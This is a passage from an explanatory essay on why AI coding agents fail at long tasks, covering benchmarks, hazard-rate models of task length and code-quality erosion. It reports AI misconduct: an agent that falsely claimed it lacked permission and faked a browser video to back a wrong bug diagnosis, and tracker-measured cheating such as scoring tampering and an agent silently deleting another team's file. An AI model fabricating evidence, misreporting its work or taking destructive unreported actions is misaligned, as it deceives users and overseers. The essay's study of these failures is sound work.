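In 84% of these cases the fabrication began at or after lock-in, and in the median case it began exactly at lock-in. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a consequence of failure and not a cause. That is plausible for most cases, but the timing alone can't establish it. An agent that starts faking its results has stopped trying to get real ones, so a reader looking for the last moment when recovery was possible might well choose the step where the faking began. In such a run, the decision to fabricate would have made the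 failure final.

In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu (2026) describes a convincing fabrication by an agent. In 2025 Luu asked OpenAI's Codex to find which change to a program, within a given range of dates, had introduced a bug in its user interface. The agent named a change from outside the range, which couldn't be right. After one or two more wrong answers, it named a plausible change. Luu asked it to prove or disprove this theory, and the agent reported that it had written a test that confirmed the theory.

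Luu then asked for a video of the bug in the full program, running in the normal test browser. The agent said it didn't have permission, which Luu says was untrue, and offered a video made with Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers automatically. The video showed the feature working before the change and broken after it. Something felt wrong, so Luu tried both versions by hand and found that the video was fake. The agent had built an artificial browser environment to produce those images.

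Until the video, this run resembles many of those above, in that the agent keeps producing diagnoses after earlier ones have failed. Each request for proof then led to more elaborate evidence for the same wrong answer. Luu still asks agents for videos, and finds that they report fewer false bugs when they have to produce one. But Luu has other agents check the evidence independently. For example, one looks at the video and another looks at the code that made it. Checking the code should be good at catching this kind of fake, because the code would contain the artificial browser.

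Luu's agent ran on GPT-5.0 or 5.1. Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026. The test runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, five times per variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). It counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

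The figures below for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report on the results, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
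| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The 26% and the roughly 1% for the best models aren't comparable, so they don't show that fabrication has fallen. The 26% is a share of failed runs only, while Gray Swan counts cheating in all runs and includes kinds that involve no false evidence, like the deleted file. The tasks also differ. But frequent cheating is avoidable in current agents, since one model in the table cheats in fewer than one run in a hundred, while another cheats in most runs of the same test. A user who receives a report of success therefore needs to know which model wrote it.

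### Newer models and larger programs

All seven models in Zhao and colleagues' study date from 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The tasks were also fairly small, with a median of 27 steps even in the failed runs. These agents made their decisive error at step 7, but that figure is unlikely to hold for an agent that works for several hundred steps. False premises still occur in newer models. Qwen 3.8 Max, for example, relied on its own incorrect test instead of the written standard for the mail command. But a few examples can't show whether false premises are still the leading cause.

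*Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) tested newer models on much larger jobs. Each of the benchmark's 100 tasks gives the agent a proposal that developers wrote before making a major change to a large program. One proposal was to replace Python's parser, the part that works out the structure of a program's text. The proposals average about 5,000 words and the programs 2.4 million lines of code. On average, the developers' own solutions changed about 5,500 lines in 65 files. The proposals say what the change should achieve and outline the design, but mostly leave the agent to work out which files it affects.

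The researchers tested 28 agents, made from six models and five scaffolds. The best, which used Claude Opus 5, solved 14 of the 100 tasks, and the average agent solved 3.4.

These agents failed most often at finding the relevant code. Peng and colleagues divided the blame for each failure among the phases of the work. On average, about a third went to finding the code and just over a quarter to editing it. Finding the code had the largest share for 19 of the 28 agents, and editing had the largest for the other nine.

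Agents nearly always found some of the relevant code and overlooked the rest. Depending on the agent, it opened between 46% and 86% of the existing files that the developers had changed, and usually edited between 37% and 65% of them. Agents missed these files even though they spent more steps searching than on any other activity, and most of the files they opened were ones the developers hadn't changed.

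This breakdown of failures by phase is approximate, although the paper reports it to decimal places. Peng and colleagues used fixed rules to identify failures in most phases and a language model to judge whether the agent had misunderstood the request or planned badly. They also used the developers' solution to decide which code was relevant, so an agent with a different but workable design could appear to have missed files it didn't need.

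An experiment gives firmer support because it compares the same agents on the same tasks and doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the runs. The researchers repeated the tasks with three of the agents, adding a list of the files in the developers' solution and a description of its programming interfaces. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code went from 14 solved tasks to 34, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex from 3 to 25, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode from 1 to 17. Even with this help, the best agent failed two-thirds of the tasks. The extra material told the agents what to build as well as where, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the list of files.

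The result is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that false premises are the leading cause of failure, because Peng and colleagues classified failures by the stage of work at which they occurred, not by cause. An agent that changes 40 of 65 files and then declares the job finished has presumably assumed that there were only 40, which is a false premise about the program. Nobody has labelled the LoLBench runs by cause, so how often this happens is unknown.

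LoLBench is harder to reconcile with *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which found that stronger models usually do reach the right code. The study compared the functions each agent edited with those in the reference solution, across 16,758 runs. On the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, in two of the study's three scaffolds, GPT-5 and four other fairly strong models made edits in the right functions in between 60% and 69% of their failed runs, but the edits were wrong.

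The size of the required code change probably explains most of the disagreement. The reference solutions in Kim and colleagues' data touch an average of 1.4 files and 2.1 functions, compared with 65 files and 196 functions in LoLBench, and finding two functions is much easier than finding all 196. Their results also vary by benchmark. GPT-5 had edited the right functions in 68.1% of its failures on SWE-bench Verified, but in only 31.2% on PolyBench Verified, which covers four programming languages. The model and scaffold were the same, so the tasks must account for the difference.

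Kim and colleagues examined what happened next in 914 of the failed runs where the agent had edited the right place. In the largest group, 39.7%, the agent reached the right code and then lost its progress, which they call coherence collapse. In most of these cases, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits remained in its final answer. This pattern became more common as runs got longer. In another 97 runs, the agent wrote something close to the reference solution and later overwrote or damaged it, which was no more common in long runs than in short ones.

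In five of those 97 runs, the agent wrote exactly the reference solution and later discarded it. Kim and colleagues ran the benchmark's tests on the five discarded versions, and all five passed. The decisive error in these runs came after the agent had solved the task.

The researchers propose that scaffolds save an edit once it passes the existing tests, so that later changes can't destroy it. The five passing versions show that there was something worth saving, but the researchers identified them by comparison with the reference solution, which an agent never sees. A working scaffold would have to use the project's own tests to choose which version to keep, and a wrong version may also pass those tests.

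## Do long tasks fail because small errors multiply?

A common explanation for failure at long tasks is that every step carries a small risk of error and these risks compound. If a task takes n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 69-step task half the time, and a 100-step task 37% of the time.

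In this model, a small gain in per-step accuracy lets an agent complete much longer tasks. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task the agent has a 50% chance of completing, from 69 steps to 138, and raising it to 99.9% extends that length to 693. A benchmark of single steps would barely show the change from 99% to 99.5%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument against the view that progress in language models is slowing.

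Wang, Bai and colleagues also use compounding to explain why agents do so much worse as tasks get longer. But one of their examples shows a steeper drop than compounding would produce. An agent that reliably moves a single coloured cube fails completely when the task takes three steps in a row. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, the agent would complete all three 86% of the time, so something about the longer task must be harder than three separate moves.

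### A half-life for agents

The calculation needs a count of steps, which are hard to count fairly because they vary in size. Opening a file is one step, and so is rewriting half of it. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measured each task by the number of minutes a person would need to do it. He assumed that an agent that hasn't failed yet has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate.

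A constant hazard rate gives each agent a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. An agent with a half-life of one hour finishes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. An agent's chance of finishing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is its half-life. This half-life is the same as METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time.

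Ord fitted this curve, which has one adjustable number, to METR's results on 170 tasks. It matched them about as well as METR's own curve, which has two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The half-life model predicts that every agent's 80% horizon should be about 0.32 of its 50% horizon, since setting 2^(−t/h) equal to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given how noisy the estimates were.

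Most newer models are further off. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons below, which come from METR's data file as of October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
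| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |

All six ratios are below 0.32. With a half-life of 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 should have had an 80% success rate on tasks of nearly four hours, but it is estimated to reach that rate only on tasks of up to 70 minutes. So these models fail at fairly short tasks more often than their success at long ones would suggest.

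Six misses out of six is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the models all attempted much the same tasks, so any oddity in the tasks affects every row. METR also derives both horizons from a single fitted curve, so each ratio only describes how steep that curve is. The curve is least certain at the long end. In the January 2026 version of the task suite, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. Cheating may also inflate the models' results on long tasks. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Counting such runs as successes would tend to lengthen the 50% horizon more than the 80% one.

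Ord himself gave up the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a new analysis of METR's data that uses the standard Weibull curve, which has an extra number, k, for how the risk of failure changes over time. The risk is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every model's k came out below 1, mostly around 0.6. A k of 0.6 implies a ratio of about 0.15 between the two horizons, which is much closer to the ratios in the table. It also implies that an agent would succeed about 35% of the time on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, while the half-life model predicts 25%.

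### How success falls with length for people

A constant failure rate fits people even less well. In the METR data that Ord used in 2025, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant rate, they would succeed 25% of the time at 3 hours, 6% at 6 hours and 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 12.5% and 6.25% for the last two because it halves the success rate each time the length doubles, when it should square it.) People still succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, so the gap between the prediction and the data is much larger than the paper's figures suggest. In the later Weibull analysis, the k for people was about 0.37. Ord points out that if a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

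One possible reason is that people are better at going back and fixing their mistakes. Another, which Ord also mentions, is that the data mix people of different ability. Suppose half of the people have a half-life of 10 hours and the other half have a half-life of 24 minutes. As a group, they would succeed 49% of the time at an hour and a half and 22% of the time at 12 hours, which is roughly what METR saw. No one in this example becomes more reliable as a task goes on. The weaker half rarely succeed at longer tasks, so nearly all the successes at 12 hours come from the stronger half.

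### Is the risk falling, or are some tasks just easier?

The same thing can happen with tasks. If some tasks are riskier per minute than others, an agent's successes on long tasks will come mostly from the safer ones, and its success rate will fall slowly even if the risk within each task never changes. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, examines how seriously this affects METR's curves. In one simulation, tasks varied only in difficulty, and the risk within each one was constant. A Weibull fit to the simulated results gave a k of 0.53, which suggests a risk that falls over time, and falls more steeply than with the 0.6 Ord found persuasive.

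Zhao also proves that whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's curve is compatible with a constant, rising or falling risk of failure within tasks. All six models in the table meet this condition. Their ratios are evidence against a single constant failure rate across all tasks, but they can't show whether the risk changes during a run.

Whether an agent succeeds depends far more on the task than on chance differences between runs. METR normally runs each task six times. It reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around GPT-5's 50% horizon, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had had a 50% chance of success on every run, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

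Zhao compares repeated runs of one task with single runs of longer tasks to find out whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. If the risk is the same in every minute, two one-hour runs carry as much risk as one two-hour run, so the chance that both short runs succeed equals the chance that the long run does. If the risk rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so the long run's chance of success is lower than the chance that both short runs succeed.

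None of Zhao's main analyses of METR's data found a falling risk. The comparison pointed to a rising risk for all five of the strongest models in METR's older results. In the newer results, three of the five strong models that Zhao could test in the same way showed a rising risk, but no strong model did when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed with people.

This method treats a one-hour task as the first hour of a two-hour task. METR's data can't test that assumption, because each task has only one length. The apparent rise could also mean that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs for it.

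Independent evidence suggests that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for agents. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then climbs steadily, so difficulty rises much more from 30 minutes to 5 hours than from 3 minutes to 30. The risk of failure per human minute therefore can't be constant between 2 and 30 minutes, because a constant risk would make the longer tasks noticeably harder.

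### Errors that get repaired, and errors that lead to more

The multiplication model assumes that one bad step ruins the task and that steps don't influence each other. Both assumptions are false for coding agents.

Agents can fix their own errors, which makes long tasks easier than the error-multiplication model predicts. In most of the successful Terminal-Bench runs in the previous section, the agent made an error and recovered from it. If an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Better checking can therefore help as much on long tasks as a large improvement in the AI model's accuracy.

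Long tasks can be harder when steps influence one another. Sinha and colleagues studied this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model had to look up the numbers for some of the words and add them to a running total. Models that were almost perfect on the first turn became less accurate as the turns went on.

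The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured how often the model got turn 100 right. More errors in the record made a new error more likely, an effect they call self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that a language model is built to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so a text full of wrong sums is more likely to continue with another. Using a larger model did not by itself eliminate the effect.

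Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, were largely unaffected by self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same however many errors the researchers had planted. They could also carry out far more steps in a single turn, with GPT-5 completing more than a thousand. Since today's leading coding agents run on reasoning models, self-conditioning in this narrow form is probably a smaller problem than it was in 2025.

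An agent's earlier errors can still mislead it in another way, because it may treat them as facts, as Qwen 3.8 Max did when it trusted its own incorrect test. The experiment also leaves out the main way agents repair errors. A coding agent can run its program and find out that something is wrong, but a running total never produces an error message. Zhao suggests an experiment that would cover both misleading errors and repair. It would give agents the same task cut off at several lengths, run each version repeatedly, and plant errors along the way. This would separate the effects of self-conditioning, repair, and differences between tasks.

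### Are longer runs worse runs?

If every extra step added risk, the longer of two runs at the same task should fail more often. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) looked at 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Nearly every agent had attempted nearly every task, so they could make this comparison in two ways.

Each agent's failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than its successful ones. But every agent also took more steps on harder tasks, so the reason might be only that hard tasks produce both long runs and failures. Mehtiyev and Assunção therefore compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. In this comparison, successful runs were longer than failed ones, both on average (44.0 steps versus 39.6) and on 63% of the individual tasks.

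The reversal doesn't mean that extra steps help. The comparison holds the task fixed but not the agent, and the stronger agents may simply work for longer. The data contain only one run per agent and task, so nobody can use them to compare a long and a short run by the same agent on the same task. But the reversal does show that the length of a run alone is a poor warning sign.

How an agent spends its steps is more informative than how many it takes. One task required a one-line fix to how the web framework Django rounds decimal numbers. Using the same scaffold, Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 steps and GPT-4 took 36. Claude read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and checked it several times. GPT-4 found the right file, but then edited it repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

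Across the 19 agents, three habits went with success:

- Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68). Claude Opus 4.5 typically made its first edit after about nine steps, and Claude 3 Opus began editing immediately.
- Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78).
- Agents that spent a larger share of their steps on tests and other checks solved more (0.50).

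These are correlations between agents, and the better models tend to have all the good habits, so forcing a weak model to read for nine steps might achieve little. One agent, Trae with the Doubao model, solved 78% of the tasks while spending almost no steps on checks. The habits also barely changed with the size of the fix, so a weak agent that edited too early on large fixes did the same on small ones.

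Mehtiyev and Assunção also found 12 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, although each correct fix was at most ten lines in a single file. People had rated all 12 as taking under an hour, and four of them under 15 minutes. Small errors multiplying can't explain why every agent failed such short tasks.

One of these tasks was a bug in matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution setting. When a user saved a figure and loaded it again, matplotlib saved the doubled value and doubled it again, so the setting went from 200 to 400 to 800. The correct fix was three lines that save the original value. The best agent found the right file and understood the doubling. It then spent its 61 steps trying to prevent the doubling entirely by editing four other files that deal with display.

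In 10 of the 12 tasks, the best agent failed because it misjudged where a fix belonged or how much it should cover. A few of these verdicts may be harsh, since the agents' patches ran and passed their own tests, and a hidden test can reject a fix that would have been good enough for a user. The doubled setting is still a real example of treating a symptom and leaving the cause.

### Consistent and inconsistent failure

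An agent that fails a task six times may make the same error every time or six different ones. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research programme, splits a model's error into bias, the part that recurs on every attempt, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. Incoherence is the paper's term for the share of error that comes from variance. The matplotlib failure looks like bias, because 19 agents all missed the same small fix. An agent that breaks a different feature on each attempt has high variance.

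The study covered multiple-choice questions, coding tasks from SWE-bench and safety tests. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures were. Harder tasks take longer, but difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because incoherence also rose when a model happened to reason for longer than usual on the same question. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often no better or even worse.

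Incoherence would grow if chance errors accumulated, because each attempt would go wrong in a different place. It would also grow if longer runs gave early accidents more time to push the work in different directions. Incoherence is the random share of the error, so it can rise while the total error falls. For example, a model that stops making consistent errors but keeps making random ones becomes both more incoherent and more useful.

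### What multiplication explains and what it misses

Multiplying errors are a good explanation of why an agent can do well on the parts of a job and badly on the whole. Claude Opus 5.5 showed this gap in Multi-step SWE, but the gap was smaller than independent failures would produce. Even the shortest chains have five stages, and if the model passed each stage independently at its 56.8% rate, it would complete only 6% of those chains. It completed 18.5% of the full chains, presumably because its failures were concentrated in certain tasks and it passed most stages of the others.

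This affects whether a failed task is worth running again. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, at least one of five attempts would succeed 97% of the time. But in METR's results for GPT-5, a third of the tasks failed every time they were run, so even many more attempts would solve little more than two-thirds of them. Retrying helps when an agent fails by chance, but fixing the matplotlib bug required a different idea about where to make the change.

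The model also cannot account for a step that passes at first but causes problems later. The free-text phone number in the sign-up example would have passed every test on the day the agent wrote it, so the calculation counts it as a successful step.

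## Do agents choose designs that are hard to extend?

A design like the free-text phone number causes no trouble until somebody has to build on it, and most benchmarks stop before then. They give the agent a program that people wrote, ask for one change and score the result. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, instead had agents extend their own code repeatedly as new requirements arrived. ("Slop" is slang for the bulky, low-quality code that AI systems often produce.)

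### How SlopCodeBench works

The benchmark has 36 problems, up from 20 in an early version. Each problem has three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets an empty folder and a description of a small program to write. At each later checkpoint, it gets a description of new features and has to add them to the code it already wrote.

The descriptions cover only what a user of the program would see, such as its commands and the format of its output. The agent decides how to organise the code and never sees the tests. The problems could be solved in any programming language, but so far the researchers have tested agents only in Python.

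One problem, code_search, is to build a tool that searches a folder of source code. It has five checkpoints:

1. The tool finds exact text in Python files, or text that matches a regular expression (a pattern for strings of characters).
2. It also searches JavaScript and C++ files.
3. It finds code by its structure. A rule can now contain placeholders, so that `print($X)` matches any call to "print", whatever is inside the brackets.
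4. It can select code by further structural rules and rewrite what it finds.
5. It also handles Go, Rust and Java.

At checkpoint 1, the tool can treat every file as plain text, but at checkpoint 3 it has to parse the file to find where a call to "print" ends, because the call may contain other calls or run over several lines. An agent that built its tool entirely around regular expressions now needs a second way of searching. If the agent also wrote its Python handling into the main loop, it has to rework that code at checkpoints 2 and 5.

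*Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, a blog post by the benchmark's lead author about the 20-problem version, shows what several agents did at checkpoint 3. Claude Opus 4.5 added one branch to the function that handles rules and put the structural search in a separate class. This was somewhat wasteful, because it analysed each pattern again for every file, but another kind of rule could be added the same way. In GPT-5.2-Codex's version, the same function grew to over 140 lines. It goes through the list of rules twice and builds the output record in four separate places, so anyone who adds a field to the record has to find and update all four.

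### Structural erosion and verbosity

To compare thousands of programs, the researchers needed measures that a computer could calculate. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already too complex. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of points where a function's path can branch, plus one. Each function then gets a "mass":

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

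erosion = mass of the functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has three functions. One has 100 lines and a complexity of 20, so its mass is 20 × 10 = 200. The other two each have 25 lines and a complexity of 5, so each has a mass of 5 × 5 = 25. Only the first is above the threshold, so erosion is 200 ÷ 250 = 0.8.

The large function has 19 branch points. If the agent splits it into three functions with 6, 6 and 7 branch points, their complexities are 7, 7 and 8, and erosion falls to zero, even though the program still has the same branches. Splitting may well make the code easier to read, but it can also spread closely related logic over three places, and erosion is zero in both cases.

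Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or copied:

verbosity = lines that are flagged, duplicated or both ÷ all lines

The flags come from 137 rules that detect wordy code, such as storing a value in a variable that the program uses only once. If a program has 1,000 lines, of which 300 are flagged, 150 are duplicates and 50 are counted in both groups, its verbosity is (300 + 150 − 50) ÷ 1,000 = 0.4.

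### How one failed test sinks the later scores

SlopCodeBench reports three solve rates for each agent. A core solve means the program passes the tests of behaviour that the description explicitly states or shows. An isolated solve means it passes every test of the current checkpoint's new requirements, including error handling and unusual cases. A strict solve means it also passes every test from earlier checkpoints.

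Suppose an agent's first version of code_search reports the wrong column when a match comes after an accented letter, and one hidden test checks this. The agent fails checkpoint 1. The same test runs again at checkpoints 2 through 5, but the agent never sees its result, so no test feedback alerts it to the bug. Even if its four extensions have no other bugs, its strict score is zero out of five, while its isolated score can be four out of five.

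The best agent in the paper, which used GPT-5.5, strictly solved 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). It had 55 isolated solves and 131 core solves. None of the 15 models the researchers tested solved any problem from start to finish.

By November 2026 the best strict rate had risen to 16.3%, on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*. That is three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5 solved. Some of the leading runs are below. (Effort is a setting for how much the model reasons.)

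| Model | Effort | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 66.3% | 0.70 | $1.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | $1.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | $7.91 |
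| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | $4.17 |

The leaderboard did not yet include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Among the models listed, newer ones weren't reliably better at structure. For example, GPT-5.5 had lower erosion than either run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the two models that appear twice, each had lower erosion at higher effort, but for Opus 5.5 the higher effort quadrupled the cost without solving more checkpoints.

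These programs are more useful than a strict rate of 16% suggests, because the strict measure gives a program that passes three-quarters of its tests the same score as one that doesn't start. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) ran four cheaper models on 35 of the problems and counted the share of hidden tests that passed at the last checkpoint. With only a general reminder to write good code, the models averaged between 67% and 78%.

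A failed checkpoint also doesn't imply a bad design. In code_search, the required order of certain results is shown only in an example, so an agent that overlooks the example will fail however well it organised the code. Averaged over the agents, the core solve rate fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, and the isolated rate fell from roughly 26% to 7%. These declines are consistent with designs that get steadily harder to extend, but later checkpoints may also be harder in themselves. For example, searching by structure is harder to implement than searching for exact text, even for someone who starts from perfect code.

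### How the code changed

The code itself gives stronger evidence about design. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. On average, the number of highly complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the complexity of its worst function rose from 27.5 to 69.0.

For example, on a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 built a command-line tool whose main function grew from 38 lines and a complexity of 13 at the first checkpoint to 240 lines and a complexity of 92 at checkpoint 8. The agent first read the user's options with argparse, a standard Python library, but by checkpoint 8 it had replaced argparse with its own loop. A user can write an option as "--role admin" or "--role=admin", so the loop has two branches for each option. The agent wrote out the same pair of branches for seven options, although one short helper function could have handled them all.

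In circuit_eval, a problem about simulating digital circuits, Opus 4.5 wrote a 65-line function at checkpoint 3 to read numbers in the notation circuit designers use. Checkpoint 4 introduced a third value, X, for a signal that is neither 0 nor 1. To accept X, the agent made a 75-line copy of the function, although adding a parameter to the original would have been enough. It also copied most of the class that evaluates circuits.

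*Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* presents this as a clear case of bad design. The duplication is untidy, but it caused no extra editing before the problem ended. Neither of the two number-reading functions changed again in the remaining four checkpoints, during which the agent added more than 4,500 lines of other code. If a later checkpoint had introduced a new way of writing numbers, the agent would have had extra editing to do. Whether duplication makes a program harder to extend therefore depends on which requirements come next.

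### The comparison with human projects

Orlanski and colleagues calculated the same scores for 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to large frameworks. They also sampled up to 30 versions from each project's history to see how the scores changed.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share with rising erosion | 77% | 53% |
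| Share with rising verbosity | 75.5% | 68% |

The 53% figure is based on only 196 of the projects, and the 68% figure on 378. Human code also tends to get worse on these measures, and it becomes more verbose nearly as often as the agents' code does.

Nobody has had people do the 36 problems, so the table compares agents' work with human work of a different kind. The human projects are all still maintained, so the sample is less likely to include projects whose owners gave up because the code became too tangled. Many of the human projects are also large. Adding a feature to a 100,000-line program hardly changes its average, while the second checkpoint of a SlopCodeBench problem may double the program's size.

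Erosion grows five times faster in the agents' code (0.026 per checkpoint, against 0.005 between sampled versions of human projects), but this difference is hard to interpret because the intervals aren't comparable. Each checkpoint adds a substantial new feature, while a change in a human project may only correct a typo, and sampled versions may be a year apart.

Extending the code also doesn't explain most of the gap between 0.68 and 0.34. A problem has five or six checkpoints on average, and at 0.026 per checkpoint, erosion would rise by only about 0.12 over a whole problem. Most of the gap must have been there at the first checkpoint, before the agents had extended anything. Agents may put too much into one function from the beginning, or small command-line programs may look like that whoever writes them. Early versions of small programs written by people would be a fairer comparison than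 the latest versions of mature ones.

A high score can also result from a deliberate design choice. Transformers, a widely used library of AI models, has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average. Its score is high because each family of models has a separate file, and much of the code is repeated across these files.

### What better instructions changed

The prompt used for these results told the agents to write a program that solved the specification, and added, "That is all you need to do." An agent that follows this literally has no reason to spend time on code quality.

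The researchers therefore tried two other prompts with three of the models. The anti-slop prompt asks for clean code and lists things to avoid, such as huge functions, heavy nesting and unnecessary checks. The plan-first prompt tells the agent to plan, write a simple solution, make sure it is correct and then refactor, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. The table gives average erosion, with the strict solve rate in brackets.

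| Model | Plain prompt | Anti-slop | Plan-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 (11.2%) | 0.42 (11.2%) | 0.55 (8.2%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 (10.7%) | 0.28 (9.2%) | 0.39 (9.7%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 (14.8%) | 0.21 (9.2%) | 0.29 (8.2%) |

Both prompts lowered erosion for all three models. GPT-5.5's average fell below the human projects' 0.34 with either prompt, and GPT-5.4's did with the anti-slop prompt. So agents' code is twice as eroded as people's only when the agents' instructions don't mention quality.

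The prompts mostly improved the first version of the code. Erosion generally kept rising at later checkpoints, about as fast as it did without the prompts. The exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code improved between the first and last checkpoints.

The wording of the anti-slop prompt may have contributed to the continued rise. From the second checkpoint onwards it contains the instruction "Focus only on adding in the new features/changes", and its list of things to avoid includes "A ton of helper methods". An agent that follows these instructions will tend to avoid reorganising old code or splitting up a long function. The plan-first prompt is a better test because it includes an instruction to refactor at every checkpoint, and the decline continued for all three models under that prompt.

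The prompts raised costs by about 12% on average, and they may have made the programs less correct. GPT-5.5's strict solves fell from 29 to 18 with the anti-slop prompt and to 16 with plan-first. Each model was run only once with each prompt, and a single early bug can prevent several strict solves, so the true effect could be much smaller. Core solve rates changed by less than four percentage points.

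### Foresight and restructuring

A program can end up poorly designed because its author didn't foresee a requirement, or didn't reorganise the code after the requirement arrived. It would be unfair to blame an agent for most failures of foresight. The first description in code_search specifies exactly two kinds of rule, with no sign that the tool will later search by structure. An agent that built a full parser at that stage would have been guessing, and would have wasted the effort if the next request had been for something else. *slop code bench*, the benchmark's announcement, points out that nobody building real software can know the whole specification in advance.

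Some future requirements are easier to guess. The same description lets each rule have a list of languages, but Python is the only language allowed. A thoughtful designer might infer that more languages may be added later, and keep the Python-specific code separate.

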